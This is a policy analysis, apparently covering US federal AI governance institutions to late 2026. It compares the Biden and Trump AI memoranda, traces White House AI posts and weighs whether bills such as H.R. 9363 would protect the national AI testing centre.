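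No statute requires the posts. Trump's budget office could have dropped them when it replaced the memorandum on 3 April 2025, but the new version, M-25-21, kept them. It "closely follows" Biden's guidance, as MeriTalk put it. The main features compare like this:

| Subject | M-24-10 (Biden, March 2024) | M-25-21 (Trump, April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer | Every agency names one within 60 days | Same, for agencies that don't have one |
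| Governance board | Senior officials in the largest agencies | Kept |
| Chief AI officers' council | Budget office chairs it | Kept |
| List of AI uses | Published every year | Kept |
| Riskier uses | Two categories, affecting rights or safety | One category, "high-impact AI" |
| Safeguards for riskier uses | Testing, impact assessments, monitoring, human oversight, appeals | Mostly kept |
| Discrimination and opting out | Agencies must look for and reduce discrimination, and offer opt-outs where practicable | Specific requirements dropped |
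| Deadline for the safeguards | December 2024 | April 2026 |

The last two rows contain the biggest cuts. For example, an agency using AI to help decide benefit claims would still have to test the system and let people appeal, but it would no longer have a specific duty to check whether the system treated some groups worse than others. It would also have sixteen more months to put the remaining safeguards in place.

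The administration described the change as a much sharper break. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) contrasts the new approach with the previous "risk-averse" one and calls the officers "change agents". The emphasis did change, since Biden's memorandum gave managing risk at least as much weight as encouraging use. Two months later, Howard Lutnick similarly attacked the AI Safety Institute's old mission but kept most of its work.

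### Who wanted them?

Trump's officials had their own reasons to keep the posts. OMB says the officer's task is to "champion their agency's AI goals". An administration that wants departments to adopt AI quickly needs someone in each one to do that work, and appointing an existing official costs almost nothing.

Some of the chief AI officer's duties also came from Trump's first term. In December 2020 he signed Executive Order 13960, which required agencies to list their uses of AI and name officials responsible for following its principles. Biden never revoked it, and Congress made the lists a legal requirement in 2022. M-25-21 cites the 2020 order as one basis for requiring chief AI officers. This history would have made it harder for a successor to present the posts as purely Biden's idea.

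Congress had helped in another way. A law that Trump signed that same month requires the budget office to give agencies guidance on AI and keep it up to date. The law doesn't require chief AI officers, but it meant the budget office had to replace M-24-10 with something, and editing the existing text was easier than starting again.

Timing may also have mattered. The AI council ended within hours of the inauguration. The new memorandum covering the chief AI officers came 73 days after the inauguration, about ten days past Trump's deadline, so officials had time to decide which parts of the system they wanted.

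The requirement doesn't guarantee that an officer has the staff to do the job well. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a technology official at the Agriculture Department said staff cuts had made it unworkable to keep people checking what AI systems do. Human oversight is one of the safeguards that M-25-21 kept for high-impact uses. One official's comment can't show how common the problem is, but it shows how an agency could have a chief AI officer and still struggle to meet the rules that officer enforces.

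The network's head has also changed. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Greg Barbaccia to leave federal CIO role at end of August* that Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, was due to leave at the end of August 2026, and that a budget office spokesperson described him as "Federal CIO and Chief AI Officer". Congress created the CIO job in 2002, but the budget office can give the Chief AI Officer title to anyone.

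### Who runs AI policy in the White House?

Trump has created several White House AI posts, none of them established by statute. A president can appoint White House staff without Senate confirmation and largely outside the normal federal hiring rules. Each post therefore lasts only as long as the sitting president wants it filled.

The best-known post is the special adviser for AI and crypto. Trump announced in December 2024 that the investor David Sacks would take it. Sacks was a "special government employee", a status for people the government expects to employ for no more than 130 days a year, so he could keep his career outside government. Trump's January 2025 order put the special adviser and two other officials in charge of writing a national AI plan. Sacks gave up the post in 2026 and became co-chair of PCAST, according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton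 as new AI czar* (2026).

Sriram Krishnan, the senior policy adviser on AI and the plan's other main White House author, was due to leave soon afterwards, at the end of June, to start an outside institution working on AI policy. *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026) credits him with shaping the plan. South China Morning Post's *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026) noted that he was leaving just as Trump considered having the government buy stakes in AI companies.

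The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* describes the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, who had no AI title, as the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for eight months of 2026. She directed the departments and agencies that worked on AI policy, roughly the job Biden had created the White House AI Council to do.

Trump then gave the title of AI czar to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. On 4 October he announced on social media that Clayton would lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". NPR lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering.

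The force's stated job is to coordinate the government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. Some of those groups had seats on the Homeland Security board that the department emptied in 2025. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, writes that the force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The report would be due about 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement.

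Wiles left a month later. Miller became chief of staff on 9 November, according to WFTV's *Susie Wiles, Chief of Staff to leave White House* (2026). The "void" in The Information's headline fairly describes what can happen when coordination depends on one person, although Clayton was already in his new role by then. A council with a secretariat would at least have given the next chief of staff files and a meeting schedule.

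Clayton still led the force in early December. Its output is less clear. Giella credits it with new guidance for companies on AI compliance, but that guidance comes from the Justice Department's "Super Intelligence Task Force", which may be a different group.

### Legal basis or usefulness?

The table shows each body's position in December 2026, or the latest known position where that is earlier.

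| Body | Legal basis | Creator | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Initiative Office | Statute | Congress, 2021 | Exists in law; separate activity unclear |
| National AI Advisory Committee | Statute | Congress, 2021 | Exists in law; membership and activity unclear |
| White House AI Council | Executive order | Biden, 2023 | Ended January 2025 |
| Homeland Security AI Safety and Security Board | Secretary's decision, on Biden's orders | Mayorkas, 2024 | Members dismissed January 2025; no known replacement |
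| US AI Safety Institute | Commerce Department decision | Biden's Commerce Department, 2023 | Active under a new name |
| Chief AI officers and their council | Budget office memorandum | Biden's budget office, under his 2023 order | Still required, with more emphasis on adoption |
| Special adviser for AI and crypto | Presidential appointment | Trump, 2025 | Sacks left in 2026; unclear whether anyone holds the post |
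| Senior policy adviser on AI | Presidential appointment | Trump, 2025 | Krishnan due to leave June 2026; successor unclear |
| Super Intelligence Force | Presidential announcement | Trump, 2026 | Active under Clayton |

The bodies in the first six rows existed before the handover, so we can use them to test the two explanations. A prediction in January 2025 that the statutory bodies would last and the others would end would have been right about the first four, at least in terms of legal existence. It would have been wrong about the institute and the chief AI officers, which have the clearest record of continuing work.

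An office's usefulness to the new administration better predicts whether its work continued. Trump's officials wanted agencies to use more AI, and the chief AI officers could help with that. They also wanted to know whether advanced models posed security risks, and the institute could test the models. They had much less use for a council built around Biden's order, or for a board of executives who could already talk to Trump directly.

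This explanation may be hindsight. For the chief AI officers, some evidence predates the decision to keep them, because Trump's 2020 order had already asked for lists of AI uses and the responsible officials. There is less such evidence for the institute. The two bodies that ended did so in mass cancellations, so perhaps nobody asked whether they were useful until they were gone.

A body's legal basis is the better guide to how it could end and how fast. Ending the council required no separate decision, while ending the board required a secretary's memo. Ending the chief AI officer posts would have required the budget office to leave them out of its new rules. Abolishing the initiative office would have taken an act of Congress, though an administration could have ignored the office without one.

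On this evidence, usefulness is the better predictor of whether the work continues, but a poor predictor of whether a particular body survives. The evidence is very limited, covering only six bodies and one handover. The White House still needed someone to coordinate AI policy after January 2025, and in less than two years, under the same president, it relied on Sacks, then Wiles, and then gave the title to Clayton.

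## What do the findings predict for AI bodies, and would a statute help?

A statute would make the US centre harder to close, but it wouldn't stop a president from ignoring the centre or understaffing it. Members of Congress put forward three versions of such a statute in 2026, and none had become law by early December. Both House versions would expire within five years of passing.

### Three ways to write the centre into law

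Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, acted first by reintroducing the Future of AI Innovation Act (Office of Senator Todd Young, *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act*, 2026). The Senate commerce committee had approved a version of the bill by voice vote in 2024, according to MeriTalk, so the idea had some support in both parties before Trump returned to office.

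In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Two weeks later, Obernolte introduced a much narrower bill, H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

| | Future of AI Innovation Act | Great American AI Act draft | H.R. 9363 |
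|---|---|---|---|
| Stage reached | Introduced in the Senate, February 2026 | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Approved by House committee, June 2026 |
| Home | NIST | Commerce Department | NIST |
| Money authorized | No figure in the sponsors' summary | $100 million a year for 2027–29, plus fees | $20 million a year for 2027–32 |
| End date | None in the sponsors' summary | Three years after enactment | Five years after enactment |
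| Role | Voluntary standards and evaluations | Standards, evaluations and licensing of private auditors | Standards and voluntary testing, with no regulatory power |

The draft would make the centre much more like a regulator. The centre would license private auditors to check whether AI developers follow new safety rules, and refer problems to the attorney general. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that the draft would also stop states from regulating how companies develop the most advanced models.

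H.R. 9363 avoids those fights, and the House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0. The committee accepted a substitute text with what it called technical changes, and added work on AI agents and on AI that does AI research.

The funding level was harder to settle. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reported that Obernolte called the $20 million in his own bill "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. The committee's chairman also wanted more money but did not want to endanger the bill. Even $20 million is twice what Congress provided for 2026. But the bill would only authorize the spending, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

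### Where the bills stand

AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists the committee vote of 25 June as the last action on H.R. 9363. The sponsors of the larger draft turned part of it into a separate bill on advanced models, announced in Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that bill going to two committees on 23 July, with no later action. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

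The annual defence bill is the obvious route to a statute, because Congress passes one every year and members attach unrelated measures to it. Congress created both the National AI Initiative Office and the cyber director's office that way. H.R. 9363 and the draft would amend the AI section of the defence act that created the AI office.

Codifying the centre through the defence bill looks difficult this year. Senate Democrats blocked the bill in the summer in a dispute over Iran, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. By mid-October the House had passed its version, but the Senate had only a committee text, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). Several of the first 176 House floor amendments listed in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* concern AI, but none of those would codify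 the centre. Negotiators could still add such a provision to the final text.

They tend to leave out anything that could keep the bill from passing. MeriTalk reported that in December 2025 they dropped a ban on state AI laws even though Trump supported it. A short bill that passed its committee unanimously has a better chance of being added to such a bill than the larger draft, which contains a similar ban.

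### Which terms would matter?

H.R. 9363 would place the centre in NIST by law, so a commerce secretary could no longer move it with a memo. The draft requires only that the secretary establish a centre. Neither text would clearly stop the centre's staff from reporting informally to White House officials, as they reportedly began to do in 2026.

H.R. 9363 gives the director eight duties, and the draft gives 27, including a list of occupations that need AI training. A longer list doesn't necessarily offer more protection. Under Carter, OSTP ignored the broad survey that Congress had required. Duties usually last when another part of the government wants their results, and for this centre that probably means testing models for security risks.

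**Access.** Both House texts would require the White House to include the director in any interagency process on AI policy, and would let the director send assessments directly to OSTP and the National Security Council. This responds to a weakness, since Trump's June 2026 order on advanced models did not mention the centre. But including the director would not oblige anyone to consider the director's views.

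H.R. 9363 allows but does not require the director to publish evaluations, and it forbids publishing a developer's information without consent. The White House could therefore have stopped the centre's reviews of American models in 2026 even if the bill had been law. The yearly report to Congress would help a little. It must cover the centre's budget, goals and staffing gaps, so members would not have to rely on leaks to learn that the centre was losing staff.

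Of the provisions in the two House texts, the draft's fees offer the strongest protection against an agency being left without money or staff. Auditors and large developers would pay into a separate fund that the director could spend without waiting for Congress. James and colleagues found that British agencies were somewhat safer when they depended less on the annual budget. The draft would also remove the existing legal limit of 15 experts whom NIST can hire on special terms, whereas H.R. 9363 would set a limit of 15 for the centre.

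Under H.R. 9363, the secretary would choose the director without Senate confirmation, and the director would decide which AI systems count as advanced enough to test. Similar freedom to adapt seems to have helped OSTP survive.

H.R. 9363 would rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name since 2023. Putting the name in law would make it harder to change. Trump's "super intelligence" order left statutory names alone, so the centre would have kept its previous name if that name had been set by statute.

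The end dates could undo much of this. If H.R. 9363 became law in March 2027, the centre's statute would expire in March 2032, six months before the end of the last year of authorized funding. The draft's three years would run out in March 2030, and renewal would need the next president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

The centre wouldn't have to close on expiry, since a secretary could keep it open on the same basis as today. But PRIA's bill-tracking page, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, notes that the legal protection for companies' confidential information would expire too. Companies might then share less.

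Lewis's results also suggest that a statute with an early end date might protect the centre less than its supporters expect. Agencies meant to be temporary faced 3.67 times the usual hazard, and statutory ones 0.48 times, so an agency with both features would face about 1.8 times the hazard of one with neither. This probably exaggerates the danger, because a five-year review date is not the same as a plan to close.

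### What do the hazard ratios imply?

Lewis's ratios can give a rough idea of how much a statute without an end date might help. This example assumes the centre has a 3% chance of closing each year when it has no statute, the president comes from the party that created it, and government is divided. A president from the other party multiplies that chance by 1.68, unified government by 1.95, and a statute by 0.48.

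Carpenter and Lewis's figures suggest that a statute would help the centre, which rests on a department head's decision, about as much as it would help a body created by executive order. Dividing their ratio for statutes (0.35) by their ratio for departmental orders (0.68) gives about 0.51, almost the same as the equivalent figure for executive orders.

| Period and government | Yearly hazard, no statute | Yearly hazard, statute | Chance of lasting, no statute | Chance of lasting, statute |
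|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–29, Republican president, Democratic Congress | 5.0% | 2.4% | 90% | 95% |
| 2029–33, Democratic president, divided government | 3.0% | 1.4% | 89% | 94% |
| 2029–33, Democratic president and Congress | 5.9% | 2.8% | 79% | 89% |
| 2029–33, Republican president, divided government | 5.0% | 2.4% | 81% | 91% |
| 2029–33, Republican president and Congress | 9.8% | 4.7% | 66% | 82% |

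Each row gives the centre's chance of lasting through that period alone, assuming that control of Congress doesn't change during it. The statute adds between 5 and 16 percentage points. Even without one, the chance is above 50% in every row.

These numbers are not a forecast. The 3% is a guess, and doubling it would change the last row to 42% without a statute and 67% with one. The calculation also assumes that a statute passed years after a body's creation protects it as well as one passed at the start, which Lewis didn't test. It also attributes the whole difference between statutory and other agencies to the statute. If half of that difference (on the model's logarithmic scale) came from the broad support that statutory bodies tend to have, the 82% in the last row would fall to about 75%.

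The model also fits the centre's politics badly. A Republican president counts as unfriendly because the Biden administration created the centre, even though Republicans rebuilt it and sponsor the bill to codify it. The table omits Lewis's adjustment for a change of House majority, which would fit even worse. Republicans held the House in November 2023, so a Democratic House would count as a threat to a body set up by a Democratic administration.

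The largest omission is emptying. A centre with four employees and no access to new models would count as a success in every row.

### The Democratic Congress from January 2027

Closure looks unlikely in the next two years. The party that created the centre will control its appropriation, and Trump's administration has already decided to keep it. There is also outside demand. *Future of AI Innovation* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026) collects endorsements of the Senate bill from a software trade association and groups that campaign for AI safety. In November, a technology industry coalition called on the new Congress to set safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

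A more serious risk is that the centre will be emptied of staff. It had an acting director in November, and the White House had reportedly planned to take three of its senior officials. Democrats can hold hearings on both and fund permanent posts inside NIST, but they can't make Trump's officials use the centre's findings.

A narrow bill like H.R. 9363 would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Kratsios has supported codification, though for a narrower centre. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as sceptical of strict requirements on companies. The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the larger draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

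The centre's risk would rise if Democrats made it enforce rules that Trump opposes. In 2025 it helped that Lutnick could present the centre's work as security testing that burdened nobody. A president who saw the centre as the other party's regulator would have a new reason to cut its resources or close it. Its supporters therefore face an awkward trade-off, because the powers that would make the centre more important would also create opposition to it.

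The centre could be renamed again at any time without a statute, and this would be the least harmful of the three outcomes unless its tasks changed with its name.

### The president who takes office in January 2029

Trump can't be elected again, so the centre will face a new president in 2029 whichever party wins. Even a Republican successor might close it, because leaders often drop bodies that a colleague from their own party set up or remade, as Liz Truss did with Britain's science council. A Democrat would have less reason to close a body that Biden's administration started, and would probably be more tempted to put "safety" back in its name.

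Either president could claim some credit for the centre, an advantage that few of the bodies in this history had at a handover. That advantage would be smaller if the centre had spent 2028 in a public fight with one of the parties.

If its leaders have moved to the White House by inauguration day, they will probably leave with the outgoing administration, and the next president will inherit testers with nobody in charge. Appointing a respected permanent director inside NIST well before the election would reduce this risk.

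Money for hiring is safer if it comes in 2027 than in 2028. A large budget increase in 2028 would leave many new employees on probation in January 2029, as most of the centre's staff were in early 2025.

Of the other AI bodies the next president will inherit, the Super Intelligence Force, which has no permanent office behind it, is the most likely to disappear. Chief AI officers have a better chance of surviving if the president wants agencies to use AI, and the National AI Initiative Office will almost certainly still exist in law.

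### Should an AI body be hard to close?

A body can last too long. The centre depends on AI companies for access to their models, and H.R. 9363 would require the director to consult developers before publishing standards. Over time, the centre's staff could adopt the companies' view of the risks, especially if they expect to work for them later. The draft's fees would add a financial tie.

Closing the centre every few years wouldn't solve this, because a body at risk of closure also needs powerful allies, and the companies are the most useful ones it could have. Secure public funding, limits on moving between the centre and the companies, and published results would address the problem more directly. H.R. 9363 would provide some funding, but it leaves publication to the director.

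Politicians can also take over a durable body. The statute behind the US climate programme kept its national assessment going, which allowed the Trump administration to hand it to a critic of mainstream climate science. A lasting AI centre could similarly end up with a director chosen to issue reassuring reports. Supporters of a statute can fairly reply that a legal duty at least leaves later officials something to restore, though the public might have trusted a few misleading reports by then.

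AI also changes unusually fast. The draft defines an advanced model partly as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and such a threshold can soon cover too many models or miss dangerous ones. H.R. 9363 needed amendments on AI agents and automated AI research a week after its introduction. Letting the director update the definitions answers much of this objection, but it doesn't help if testing models before release stops being a useful way to find their dangers. The centre's staff would then be poorly placed to recommend their own closure.

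The strongest objection to a statute is democratic. Voters choose a president partly to change what the government does, and a president who must work through a predecessor's offices is less able to do that or to answer for the results. Reagan made a similar argument when he vetoed the bill to create a space council in 1986. The objection applies most to bodies that give the president confidential advice.

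The objection that a statute would constrain a newly elected president is weaker for a laboratory that tests products, because the president can change its priorities without destroying its ability to measure. Voters also elect Congress, and a statute only requires the president to persuade Congress to abolish the body. But a determined minority in the Senate can block most bills, so a body could survive long after most voters and most members of Congress had stopped wanting it.

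An end date answers this objection because the centre's defenders would have to win a vote to keep it, instead of its opponents having to win one to close it. A date about a year into a presidential term would give a new government time to learn what the centre does before Congress had to decide. With a March 2027 start, the draft's three-year limit would expire at roughly that point, while H.R. 9363's five-year limit would expire in the middle of the 2032 election campaign.
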